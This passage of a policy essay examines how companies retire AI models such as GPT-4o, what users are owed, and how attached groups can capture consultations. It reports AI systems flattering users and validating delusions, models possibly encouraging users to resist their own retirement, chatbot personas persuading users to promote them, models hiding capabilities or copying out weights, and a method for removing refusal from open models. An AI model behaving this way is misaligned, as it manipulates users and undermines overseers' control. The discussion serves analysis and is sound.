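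OpenAI first paid others to experiment, giving ten teams $100,000 each in 2023. When it revised its Model Spec in 2025, it surveyed more than 1,000 people in 19 countries. They ranked possible answers to awkward requests and explained their choices, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those its own rules implied. It then published the changes it was making and some it was not, with its reasons. For example, it declined to allow political messages tailored to particular people because of the risk of large-scale manipulation.

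### Would a sample work for retirement?

None of these consultations seems to have covered whether, when or how a company should retire a model. OpenAI published its survey results on 27 August 2025, less than three weeks after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then restoring it.

An ordinary random sample would be a poor way to survey users. If one user in a thousand chooses the old model, a sample of 1,000 will include one such person on average, and more than a third of the time it will include none. The company would learn only that hardly anybody minds, which it already knew. It would do better to survey perhaps 400 people who use the old model regularly and 400 who don't, and to report the two groups separately. It could ask the first group what they use the model for, whether they have tried the successor and what went wrong. It could ask the second group whether they would accept slightly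 slower answers, or a slightly higher price, to keep the old model for another six months.

This would avoid most of the problems in the other cases. It needs no turnout threshold, the people who post most would count no more than anyone else, and users would not have to break anything to get attention. But the company would still choose the questions, and the GPT-4o campaigners had already objected to how OpenAI measured demand.

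People surveyed in a sample also have no right to an answer. OpenAI's 2025 list of accepted and rejected changes was a good answer, and much more than Facebook's voters got, but nobody in the survey could have demanded it or challenged its reasoning about political messages. The Wikimedia Foundation also gave its editors fairly detailed reasons, but they had no way to appeal on the grounds that its evidence about readers was thin.

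## What are users owed when software or a device is abandoned?

Wikipedia's editors and Reddit's moderators could keep using the sites after losing their disputes. Customers are worse off when a company abandons a product that depends on the company to work. They need some way to keep the product working, and a hearing may do little to provide one, especially if the company has run out of money.

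### An implant without a manufacturer

The Argus II gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision. A camera in a pair of glasses sent video to a small wearable computer, which turned it into signals for 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patterns of light that could help them find a doorway or a kerb. The system cost about $150,000, and more than 350 people had one.

Second Sight, the American company that made it, began phasing it out in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant. In 2020 the company nearly collapsed and laid off most of its staff. Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes* cites a patient, Ross Doerr, who said that Second Sight contacted none of its patients afterwards. At least one user learned from an employee who had just lost her job that he would not get the upgrade he expected.

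By February 2022, users could no longer get upgrades or repairs, according to Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted*. One broken wire could therefore permanently end a person's artificial vision. A failed implant can also complicate an MRI scan, and removing it may be painful and expensive. Later that year, Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, which made drug implants. The combined company put the vision business into a subsidiary that worked on the brain implant rather than a new Argus.

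In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg asked what a company owes people when its device has become part of them. At a minimum, it seems to owe them spare parts, repair instructions and the cost of removal. It would have to set aside money for these before the first operation, because a company close to bankruptcy can't pay for them later. For the same reason, a right to be heard would have helped Argus users much more in 2019 than in 2020.

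### A robot whose servers closed

Embodied made Moxie, a talking robot for children that cost several hundred dollars. In December 2024 the company announced it was closing and expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days (Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024)). The robots themselves still worked, but the language models they used to talk ran in the cloud, and so did the filter that kept conversations suitable for children (HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss*).

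Parents offered to pay much higher subscriptions, asked Embodied to publish its technology and talked of buying the company, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. Former engineers eventually wrote OpenMoxie, a program that families could run on a home computer in place of Embodied's servers, and Embodied sent the robots an update that let them connect to OpenMoxie.

*What Happens When Robots Die?* points out that families had to install that update before the servers closed on 30 January 2025. Anyone who had put Moxie away over Christmas could easily have missed the deadline. OpenMoxie kept features such as daily missions and reading activities, but its *OpenMoxie Release* notice offers no customer support and refers people to a Reddit forum. For open-ended conversation, families also have to connect the robot to a commercial language model, which its provider can retire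 too.

Moxie's owners had no right to the engineers' help or to the roughly seven weeks that the servers ran after the announcement, so they were lucky to get both.

### Ways to run software without its maker

Businesses that depend on a supplier's software often prepare for the supplier's failure through source-code escrow. The supplier deposits the source code, the version that programmers can read and edit, with a neutral agent. The contract lists the events that entitle the customer to the code, usually the supplier going bankrupt, closing, or failing to maintain the product. When the customer reports such an event, the agent tells the supplier, which typically has about ten working days to object. If the supplier objects, an arbitrator or a court decides; otherwise, the agent releases the code. The customer can normally use the code only to maintain its own system.

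Escrow fails if the deposit is out of date or incomplete, so some customers pay the agent to check that the code produces a working program. Even with working code, somebody has to rebuild a cloud service's servers and replace any outside services it relied on. Customers also need bargaining power to get an escrow agreement. No family buying a Moxie could have negotiated one, but a regulator could require a company to sign one for the benefit of all its customers.

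Copyright exemptions help people who already have a copy of the software, but they don't require a company to hand anything over. American law forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, but every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions. Since 2015 one of these has let players bypass a game's server check once the publisher has announced the end of support, or once the servers have been off for six months. It covers play on the owner's machine, not rebuilding an online service. Libraries, archives and museums can also preserve server software they lawfully hold, but only for use on their premises. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against letting researchers use preserved games remotely.

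An end-of-life patch alters a program so that it stops contacting the maker's servers or can connect to someone else's. Moxie's last update was such a patch. Writing one is fairly easy if the server only checks that the customer has paid, and much harder if most of the program runs on the server.

A company can also transfer a product to another operator. NCSoft closed the online game *City of Heroes* in 2012, and fans later ran it without permission. In January 2024, more than eleven years after the closure, NCSoft gave one fan group, Homecoming, a licence to keep running the game.

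### Stop Killing Games

In spring 2024 the French publisher Ubisoft shut down the servers for *The Crew*, a racing game, and people who had bought it could no longer play it, even alone. This set off a campaign called Stop Killing Games. Its supporters used a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if at least a million people sign, including minimum numbers in a quarter of EU countries. They collected 1,294,188 verified signatures and met the minimum in 24 countries, according to the European Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026).

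The organisers wanted publishers to leave games in a playable state when support ended. They did not ask for ownership of the games, the right to make money from them or further work from the publisher after the shutdown. They also told the Commission that their demand covered only games not yet developed, which makes it much cheaper to meet because programmers can plan for a shutdown from the start.

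Publishers' associations replied that publishers might still have to re-engineer games extensively to remove the parts that depend on servers. They also said that licences for music or brands expire, and that players could face security and safety problems on servers no company supervised. Consumer groups answered that some single-player games go online only to check who the player is, so publishers could easily keep those working. They added that most customers would rather keep a game than get a refund.

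The European Commission turned the initiative down on 16 June 2026. In its reply, *On the European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) 'Stop Destroying Videogames'* (2026), it concluded that a legal duty to keep games playable "would not be proportionate", citing intellectual property, trade secrets, cost and security risks. It proposed instead to discuss a voluntary code of conduct with the industry by the end of the year. The decision is easier to defend for large online worlds than for the single-player games that consumer groups described. The Commission could have proposed a duty for those games alone, and its reply doesn't really explain why it did not.

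The same document gives users a little more than they had before by setting out how the Commission reads the Digital Content Directive. The Commission thinks the directive's rules on quality cover a service that closes altogether, though its rules on changes may not. On this reading, customers can claim back part of what they paid in advance if a company ends a service sooner than they could reasonably expect. Suppose someone pays $299.99 for a lifetime subscription to a companion app that closes after two years, and a court decides that five years would have been a reasonable expectation. A proportionate refund would be three-fifths of the price, or about $180. A ChatGPT subscriber who pays by the month would get back very little. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on any of this.

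Other attempts to pass a law have gone slowly. The California Legislature's *Protect Our Games Act* would have required publishers to offer a refund, a patch or a version that works without the publisher. LegiScan's *CA AB1921* records that the bill failed in a state senate committee on 29 June 2026. Four members voted for it and three against, but four did not vote. The committee agreed to allow another attempt. In Europe, the campaigners turned to amending the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law (Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026)). The Commission formally proposed the act in November.

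### Keeping, serving, hosting and publishing a model

People who bought *The Crew* had most of the game on their own machines, but ChatGPT's users had no part of GPT-4o on theirs. OpenAI therefore could not have sent them a patch to keep it running, and an exemption for breaking digital locks would not have helped them. Any remedy for a retired model has to start with the company, because it holds the weights.

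| What the company does | What users get | Who pays | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the weights | No access, but the model could return | The company, very little | Yes, by deleting them |
| Serves the model to paying users | The same model from the same company | Subscribers, and the company if they are few | Yes |
| Lets a third party host it | The same model from a new operator | The host and its customers | Mostly, by ending the licence |
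| Publishes the weights | A copy that anyone can run and alter | Whoever runs it | No |

Storing a model's weights is cheap. The *Open Source GPT-4o* petition puts GPT-4o at 200 to 500 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), though OpenAI has never confirmed a figure. At two bytes per parameter, that would be 400 to 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. *Model weight preservation* reports that three chatbots estimated the cost of storing a copy of one Claude model at less than $100 a year. That is a guess, but it is plausible for a file of this size. Protecting the file from thieves would cost much more.

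Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights lasts only as long as the company does, and Embodied's customers learned that a service can end with the company that runs it. An escrow agent could keep a copy of the weights if Anthropic closed. The agent would also need the software that runs the model and, for a chatbot, the system prompt, or users might get back something noticeably different from what they had lost.

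Continuing to serve the old model to paying users, as Anthropic does with Claude Opus 3, gives them the most benefit for the least risk. The company keeps control of the safeguards and can still withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But keeping a model available has a fixed cost, which a shrinking group of subscribers may not cover.

A third-party host might manage with fewer customers, because it could accept slower answers and lower profits. OpenAI already lets another company, Microsoft, run its models. A contract could require the host to keep the weights secret, check users' ages and pass on reports of harm. But OpenAI would have to trust a smaller company's security, and families might still sue OpenAI if the hosted model hurt someone.

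### Should OpenAI publish GPT-4o?

Publishing the weights would cost OpenAI little, since it would not have to run the model afterwards, but it would cost users more than the campaign's language suggests. Even by the petition's lower estimate, GPT-4o would need 400 gigabytes, five times the memory of a common 80-gigabyte data-centre chip. Compression could reduce this, at some risk to quality, but hardly anyone could run the model on a laptop. Most people would end up renting it from a hosting company, and OpenAI could have given them the same access by licensing the model to that company without making the weights public.

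On trade secrets, the campaigner BlueBeba, whose October proposal QbitAI describes, compared the weights to a finished dish and the training methods to the recipe, and said he wanted only the weights. The comparison slightly understates what releasing the weights would give away, because anyone who has them can work out how many layers the model has and how those layers fit together, and can train the model further. When OpenAI published the weights of two other models in August 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that the company still kept secret the architecture, data and methods behind its most advanced models.

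GPT-4o's secrets are probably worth much less than they were, though. The model dates from May 2024, and by September 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The *Open Source GPT-4o* petition also points out that xAI released the weights of Grok-1 and Grok-2.5. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI calls GPT-4o too outdated to offer but too valuable to release. Both can be true if newer models still use parts of GPT-4o's design, such as its speech handling. In their press release, the campaigners partly allow for this by asking for text-only weights.

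The argument about safeguards is harder to answer. Some of a chatbot's protections are separate programs, such as filters and OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations, and they would not come with the weights. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests would come with them, but people can remove it. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the activity inside each of 13 open chat models as it processed harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found a single pattern that largely controlled refusal. When they altered the weights to suppress that pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing, with little loss of ability.

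Publishing GPT-4o's weights would add little danger from weapons or hacking, because stronger open models are already available to anyone who wants to strip them of safeguards. The coalition that asked for the weights in July relied on OpenAI's low risk ratings for cybersecurity, biology and autonomy, but in the same safety report OpenAI also rated persuasion, and found that GPT-4o's writing just reached medium risk. The persuasion rating matters more, because most of the harm that people blame on GPT-4o is psychological. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), the head of a group suing OpenAI accused the model of encouraging young people to harm themselves and of drawing adults away from reality. The courts have not decided whether that is true. If it is, publication would give vulnerable people the same model with no company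 watching the conversations.

If OpenAI published the weights and later found a problem, it could not take them back, because others would go on sharing their copies. If it keeps the weights private, it can still publish them next year or in five years, when they will reveal less about its current products. By then, though, the people who miss GPT-4o now may no longer care. Still, because publication cannot be undone, OpenAI should probably keep the weights, offer paid access or license a host if enough people will pay, and set a date to reconsider publication. The coalition's fallback request, a public promise not to delete the model, would cost OpenAI almost nothing, and it is hard to think of a good reason to refuse.

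### When even keeping the weights may be reckless

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* (2025) that preserving a model's weights is not always safe. He says tests before release are unreliable, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do, and that people often discover a model's abilities months after its release. He imagines Anthropic discovering that a model it has released is extremely good at designing biological weapons, attacking computer systems or improving itself. Anthropic would need to shut it down quickly. If it kept the weights, somebody might steal them, or the model or another AI might copy them out. If the danger were severe enough, he thinks, keeping them could be "unacceptably reckless". He concludes that in such a case Anthropic should break its promise to preserve weights, and that if the case is plausible, as he believes,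 it should not have made the promise.

His first conclusion is more convincing than his second. *Model weight preservation* finds the worry fairly compelling but favours a promise with safety exceptions, arguing that nobody would believe an absolute one. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a secure building for a limited time so researchers could study what had gone wrong, then deleting it. One offline copy is easier to guard than a model running in several data centres, although the discovery of a new danger might make even that smaller risk too large.

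Escrow makes this problem worse because it gives another organisation a copy. A sensible agreement would let the company or a regulator block a release on safety grounds, subject to an independent check of the reason. These concerns matter little for GPT-4o, because the public used it for nearly two years and newer open models have overtaken it. Häggström calls the attachment to it misguided, but he objects to its flattering manner and does not suggest that its weights are too dangerous to store.

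### When a remedy afterwards is enough

Users have little reason to want a hearing if they can be sure of keeping what they would have asked for at one. Suppose OpenAI guaranteed that a licensed host would offer every retired snapshot from the day of its shutdown, at close to the old price. A developer with software built on GPT-4.1 would only need to change a web address to keep it running. Researchers need even less. It hardly matters to them that a model is unavailable for most of the year if they can get temporary access to its preserved weights when they want to check a result.

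A guarantee to users has to be made before the product is retired, and it has to cover what they actually lose. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 by its own choice, then withdrew it again six months later. Storing a model's weights would not by itself meet these requirements. A refund is enough for someone who has lost only money, but for an Argus II user, probably nothing offered after the company collapsed could have replaced a plan made beforehand.

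People attached to a companion are somewhere in between. A hosted copy of GPT-4o would bring back much of its way of talking, but not the memories of past conversations, which ChatGPT stores separately. A user might also go weeks without the companion while somebody set up the new service. Somebody would also have to choose which GPT-4o to keep. The July coalition wants the version from March 2025, while the newest dated snapshot in OpenAI's API is from November 2024. OpenAI can't tell from its storage costs which version people would miss, so even with a good guarantee, it would need to ask users before retiring the old model.

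## Could a small attached group capture the process?

If OpenAI asked its users before retiring a model, the people who would miss it would reply and most others would not. The company might then keep the model running for a small group, even though this would leave everyone else worse off. This is the risk of capture, in which a group gains control of a process meant to serve people with different interests.

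### Why people with a lot to lose are heard

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that large groups often fail to act even when every member would gain. One member's effort hardly changes the outcome, and members enjoy the result whether or not they helped, so self-interested people leave the work to others. A small group has less trouble, because a single member may gain enough to make the effort worthwhile. Olson thought this was why a small industry could win a tariff or a tax loophole that left most of the population worse off.

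The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which he said cost the country at least $5 billion a year, about $25 a person. He was sure that informed voters would reject the limit, but few people will study oil policy to save $25. In his view, politics satisfies many strong preferences of minorities and ignores the weak preferences of majorities. He also called the closure of unprofitable railway lines a notorious case of outsiders influencing an industry's decisions. Keeping an old AI model running for its fans could easily become a similar case.

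Suppose replacing a model gives each of 100 million users a benefit worth 10 cents, while 100,000 others each lose something worth $50. All these figures are invented. The second column of figures changes only the size of the loss.

| | Each attached user loses $50 | Each attached user loses $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain to 100 million users | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total loss to 100,000 users | $5 million | $20 million |
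| Net effect of replacement | $5 million gain | $10 million loss |
| One loser's stake compared with one winner's | 500 times | 2,000 times |

The company should replace the model if the loss is $50 but not if it is $200. Nearly everyone it hears from will object equally loudly in both cases, so the company can't tell from the objections alone whether to replace the model.

The company can't tell from the volume of protest which case it is in. If writing a complaint takes $5 worth of someone's time, nobody will write one to avoid losing 10 cents, but someone who would lose $50 might, and so might someone who would lose $200. Many complaints therefore suggest that many people would lose more than about $5. The company needs to know whether they would lose more than $100 on average, the point at which replacement stops being worthwhile.

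Olson's theory fits GPT-4o's users less neatly than this example suggests. A hundred thousand people is also a large group, in which one more complaint would make almost no difference. Olson thought large lobbies survived mainly because their organisations could make people join, as many trade unions did, or gave members some separate benefit. The GPT-4o campaign could not make anyone join, but it may have offered the company of people who understood the loss. Olson also admitted that his theory was not much use for groups held together by affection. Most of the model's users still kept quiet. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection, which posted nearly ten times each, equal about 5 percent of even the lowest estimate of how many people chose GPT-4o on an average day.

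A few business customers would fit the theory much better. If ten software companies would each lose $500,000 when a model closed, their total loss would be the same $5 million as in the first case. Any one of them could sensibly spend $100,000 on a lawyer with a one-in-four chance of saving the model. A hearing designed for grieving chatbot users could end up mostly serving firms like these.

### Who turns up when anyone can speak

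The best evidence about open hearings comes from local government. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings held in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns between 2015 and 2017. They recorded all 3,123 people who spoke about a proposal to build more than one home, and found 83 percent of them in the state's voter records.

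The speakers were on average almost 59 years old, compared with 51 for other voters. Women were 43 percent of the speakers and 51 percent of other voters. In the town of Arlington, where the researchers also checked property records, renters made up 39 percent of the population but only 22 percent of the speakers.

The difference in opinion was larger. Of all the comments, 63 percent opposed the new housing and 14.6 percent supported it. Yet when Massachusetts voted in 2010 on repealing a law that helps developers build affordable homes, 56 percent of voters in these places chose to keep it. The comparison is imperfect, because someone can support affordable housing in general and still have a good objection to a particular building. But even in Cambridge, where 80 percent voted to keep the law, only 40 percent of comments favoured the project under discussion.

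Einstein and colleagues found that neither the age nor the sex of the speakers predicted whether they opposed a project. They think people's stakes in the project explain the opposition better. Neighbours bear the noise and traffic of a new building, while its benefits are spread across the region, and some of the people who would live there have not moved to the town yet. A panel of AI users balanced by age and sex could be just as lopsided if its members had all volunteered because they loved the old model. Nobody on it would represent people who had yet to discover what the new model could do for them.

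Making hearings easier to attend may not make the speakers much more representative. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings from 115 California cities. About one registered voter in a thousand spoke in a given year, and 62 percent of speakers were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46 percent of other voters. When cities stopped letting people take part by video or telephone after the pandemic, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change, apart from some effect on their ages. An online hearing about an AI model would probably attract more people, but not a much more representative group.

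Neither study measured how much the speakers changed decisions. Martin and Venugopal found that only about 1 percent of council votes failed and that 87 percent were unanimous. This could mean that councils ignore objectors or that officials drop unpopular proposals before a vote.

### Do mass campaigns sway officials?

American agencies usually have to invite comments before they make a rule, and campaign groups can send them thousands of nearly identical letters. In *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Michael Herz wrote that an agency usually learns no more from 50,000 copies of a comment than from one, and that counting comments is a terrible way to add up preferences.

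In *Policy Influence*, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord grouped the organisations that lobbied on federal rules into coalitions and checked, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted. He found little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly made a coalition more successful. Campaigns did make members of Congress more likely to get involved, and coalitions backed by more members did better. But those politicians sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, which run few of the mass campaigns. Judge-Lord warns that groups may decide whether to campaign based on how likely they already are to win, which could hide a real effect of campaigning.

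He also describes work by Balla and colleagues on 1,049 letter campaigns aimed at 22 Environmental Protection Agency rules. The agency mentioned form letters less often than detailed comments, and its changes matched the requests in the detailed comments more closely.

Formal procedures offer some protection against capture by a small group. An agency has to justify its rule with facts and law, and a court may check its reasoning, so it has little reason to count supporters and opponents. OpenAI had no such procedure in August 2025, when it restored GPT-4o within days of a wave of complaints. Before the model's final retirement, PiunikaWeb (2026) described the campaign to keep it as trending because of hundreds of posts on X, a tiny number compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Loud minorities may have more influence over a company worried about bad publicity than over an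 agency that has to give reasons.

Fake participation is a separate danger. Free Press, an American group that campaigns on media policy, says New York's attorney general exposed a secret effort funded by the broadband industry to send the FCC millions of comments against its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a set of recommendations from a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggests using software to group duplicate comments. Such software works less well now that a chatbot can write the same complaint in 10,000 different ways. A company could require each objector to have an account with some history of using the model, which would stop most invented people but not a campaign that wrote comments for real users to submit.

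### Did GPT-4o help to mobilise its defenders?

Unlike a radio station's music, a chatbot can discuss its own retirement with the people who might oppose it. According to VentureBeat, some researchers saw users' campaign to keep GPT-4o as a kind of self-preservation that required no intention from the model. OpenAI had trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, so it learned to respond in ways they found warm and supportive. Users grew loyal to it and fought OpenAI's attempt to remove it.

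The OpenAI employee who posts as Roon and hoped GPT-4o would die soon took this argument furthest. He later apologised for his wording but still argued that the model flattered people and reinforced delusions, and that its defenders' passion was evidence of the problem. Treating passion as evidence is too convenient, because it would let a company dismiss any protest as a symptom. People also campaign to save libraries and local trains, and nobody takes that as a sign that the libraries or trains are harmful.

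Some of this account is well documented. Wu notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, so the company thought some users relied on the older model too much. Many people who felt attached to the model campaigned for it.

There is much less evidence that GPT-4o's answers urged people to campaign. Lai and Wu studied public posts, not the conversations that came before them. The closest evidence is Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), which is based on reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez describes chatbot "personas" that claimed to be conscious and persuaded their users to promote the personas' interests, such as by helping to create more personas. CivAI's *Parasitic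 AI* adds that these users often go on to campaign for AI rights, above all for memory and continuity. Someone who believes a chatbot has a right to continue will naturally object to its retirement.

Lopez looked for strange cases, so *The Rise of Parasitic AI* can't show how common they are, let alone how many GPT-4o campaigners were among them. One reader proposed a kinder explanation, that the users were acting out of misguided altruism because they thought they were helping fellow conscious beings in danger. The two explanations could overlap, though, because the users may have got that belief partly from the chatbot.

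Researchers could test part of this quite cheaply using the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI's API is due to offer until 14 January 2027. They could run thousands of simulated chats in which a user mentions the coming retirement, count how often the model encourages a protest, and repeat the test with a newer model. The test would miss the effect of months of conversation and the later versions that people campaigned for, so it could provide strong evidence that the model encourages protest but could not rule it out.

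Even if the model's answers persuaded some people to campaign for it, those people would still feel the loss. Their testimony would be good evidence of how much they would miss the model, but weaker evidence that it had been good for them, since a flattering chatbot could produce the same gratitude. A hearing ought to treat these as separate questions, because if attachment alone could save a model, flattering models would tend to outlast truthful ones.

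### The case for protecting a small group

Olson and Stigler explain why small groups win, but a small group can also deserve to win, as in the second case in the table. The strongest examples involve disability. On *4o*, a Change.org page that collects petitions about the model, a supporter with a spinal cord injury writes that GPT-4o remembers what they have written together and got her writing again. The campaigners' press release quotes a musician who lost the use of an arm in an accident and says the model made writing possible again. A replacement that suits most users slightly better could take away something these users need in order to work, and societies don't usually decide whether to provide accommodations such as wheelchair ramps by counting how many people don't need them.

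The campaign's statistics are much less persuasive than these accounts. The #keep4o movement cites its own survey of 604 people, which found that retirement would disproportionately harm people with disabilities. The factors in the survey's model explained about 22 percent of the variation in expected harm. The campaigners also claim that GPT-4o improved people's lives about as much as antidepressants or exercise do. The campaign's own community led the survey, so people whom the model had helped were more likely to hear about it and answer, and a low p-value doesn't correct that bias. A comparison with antidepressants would need a trial that gave some people the model and others something else. The same press release quotes a person whose irritable bowel syndrome vanished after two weeks with GPT-4o, so somebody needs to judge which testimony is credible.

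A process without users would not be neutral either, because the company is the best organised small group. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, writes that the difficulties Olson described favour concentrated industry interests over the wider public. OpenAI has lawyers, all the usage data and a direct financial interest in the result. In the case where each attached user would lose $200, if they all paid $20 a month and one in ten cancelled, the company would lose $200,000 a month in revenue. If retiring the model saved $1 million a month, the company would go ahead, even though users would lose $10 million more than they gained. Most of the harm would fall on users who stayed, so it would not appear in the company's accounts.

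There are also limits on what a small group can take. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, the economist Sam Peltzman turned Stigler's argument into a formal model and found that the costs of using politics limit both how many people win and how much they gain. A bigger transfer provokes more opposition, and the winners have to spend more to quiet it. GPT-4o's supporters might get other users to bear a hidden cost of 10 cents each. If they demanded that everyone go back to GPT-4o as the default model, the other 100 million users would soon object. Capture is therefore most likely to happen through a long series of small costs that nobody notices, such as the cost of keeping six old models running for two thousand users each.

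### An advocate for the people who stay away

A company or regulator could appoint someone to speak for users who don't take part, much as public advocates do for electricity customers. If 100 million users were each charged one cent a year, that would raise $1 million, enough for a small office with its own technical staff. The advocate could ask how much other users would gain from the computing power the old model uses. Users attached to the old model have no reason to ask this, and the company has a strong incentive to overstate the gain.

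The advocate would hear from campaigners every day but rarely from most users, who stay silent. *Policy Influence* quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who warned that an agency dealing daily with a single organised group has to "struggle mightily" to resist its influence. A fixed term and a duty to survey other users would help the advocate resist this pressure. Appointing a second advocate for the attached users would also help, because one person cannot argue both sides well and the quieter members of that group need representation too.

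### Choosing people by lot

Random selection prevents a campaign from filling the room with its supporters. Suppose a company instead holds an open hearing about the model in the table, and 5 percent of the attached users attend, along with one in 100,000 of the rest. The hearing would have 5,000 attached users and 1,000 others, so a group that makes up 0.1 percent of users would be 83 percent of those present.

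Suppose the company invites 10,000 users at random, and one user in a thousand is attached to the model. About ten of those invited will be attached. If half of them accept, along with 5 percent of the others, attached users will hold 5 of about 505 places, or 1 percent. That is ten times their share of users, but too few to control the result.

A small random panel is more likely to overlook attached users than to be captured by them. It will often include none, and it might dismiss a loss that none of its members understood. The panel should therefore hear from attached users as witnesses, and the company should survey a separate sample of them, because a small random survey will often miss them too.

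The company could also use that sample to help find out whether the average loss is nearer $50 or $200. People may exaggerate if asked directly, so the company could offer them real money to give up the old model for a few months. With 400 people, it could offer $25 to 100 of them, $75 to another 100, and so on up to $300. The share accepting each offer would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, which should be enough to tell the two cases apart. The results would be biased by wealth, because a poor person may accept $75 for something a rich person would not give up for $300, and a disabled user's ability to work shouldn't depend on how badly they need the money.

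### Asking for evidence instead of signatures

A hearing could ignore the number of objectors and ask each one for evidence of what they would lose. One well-documented account of a screen-reader tool that stopped working would outweigh 20,000 signatures. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American research and advocacy group, points out that individual comments to agencies usually include detailed reasons, and that using a campaign's wording is no reason to dismiss someone. Companies pay professionals to write their comments. A reviewer could accept a letter copied from a campaign if the sender could answer a few questions about how they use the model.

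This safeguard favors people with money and expertise, who can produce evidence more easily. Speakers at the Massachusetts meetings often cited specific statutes, and one man had commissioned his own traffic study. Someone with a serious illness may have a stronger case but no energy to document it. The company should therefore do most of the testing, by running the user's own task on both models, and users should be able to start with a short spoken statement at the hearing.

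### Remedies that leave other users alone

The best protection against capture is to limit what an attached group can win. If the most it can get is continued access to the old model for its own members, at a price that covers the cost, it cannot make other users worse off. Charging this price also tests how strongly people feel. If too few were willing to pay, the company could close the model after giving them a fair chance to keep it.

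Much of what GPT-4o's supporters wanted already fits this rule. *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, a petition with 513 signatures, asked OpenAI to offer the old model beside GPT-5 and stop sending its users' messages to the new one. *Save GPT-4o* asked for affordable access and a simple interface for people who can't code. None of these requests would have kept anyone else from using GPT-5. *Save GPT-4o* also wants the weights published, which is different because anyone could then run the model on people who had never asked for it.

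The price has to cover the computing power that the old model ties up, or other users will get slower answers. But it would also exclude some of the people with the best claims, since many disabled people have low incomes. At the invented price of $10 a month used earlier, giving 5,000 of them free access would cost $50,000 a month, or a twentieth of a cent for each of the other 100 million users. A hearing could decide who qualified. That is a much smaller question than whether the model should survive, and the attached users have most of the evidence needed to answer it.

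## Could a user process delay a safety fix?

Letting a small group pay to keep an old model places little burden on other users, but it is a bad arrangement if the model is harming the people who want it. A company that discovers such harm may need to make a safety update (a replacement meant mainly to stop or reduce harm) within hours. If users had a right to be heard first, people could be hurt before the hearing took place. GPT-4o is a good test of this worry because OpenAI changed it more than once to make it safer, users protested some of the changes, and dozens of lawsuits now accuse the company of doing too little.

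### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described reports of it supporting outright delusions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company watched early use over the weekend and decided by Sunday to act. It changed the system prompt late that night, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

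This reversal was also a replacement, because users lost the model they had been using on Saturday. A rule requiring even one week's notice before any replacement would have left the faulty version running for that week. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time.

OpenAI acted before its staff had agreed on what went wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes one model designer who blamed the system prompt, and the head of model behaviour, who thought the company had handled user feedback with too little nuance. In a fuller account published on 2 May, OpenAI blamed several training changes that had each looked good separately, including a new reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. The company could fix the problem without knowing the cause because it still had the earlier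 version. Keeping old models can therefore help with safety as well as benefit users who are attached to them.

Users helped cause the fault and then helped expose it. In a small trial before the launch, people liked the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the trial and launched the new version. Within three days, public complaints and its own monitoring had shown that the testers were right. A hearing would repeat OpenAI's mistake if it counted how many people liked a model, but examining particular bad answers might have caught the fault.

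The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, found that the restored March version of GPT-4o was still sycophantic. OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default for about another 100 days, and no user process caused that delay.

### Sending sensitive conversations elsewhere

OpenAI's next safety measure left GPT-4o in place but routed some conversations to another model. The company announced the routing on 2 September 2025 as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". By the end of the month, The Decoder reported, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was describing a system that switched models on any sensitive or emotional topic. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley said that the system decided message by message and that each switch was temporary.

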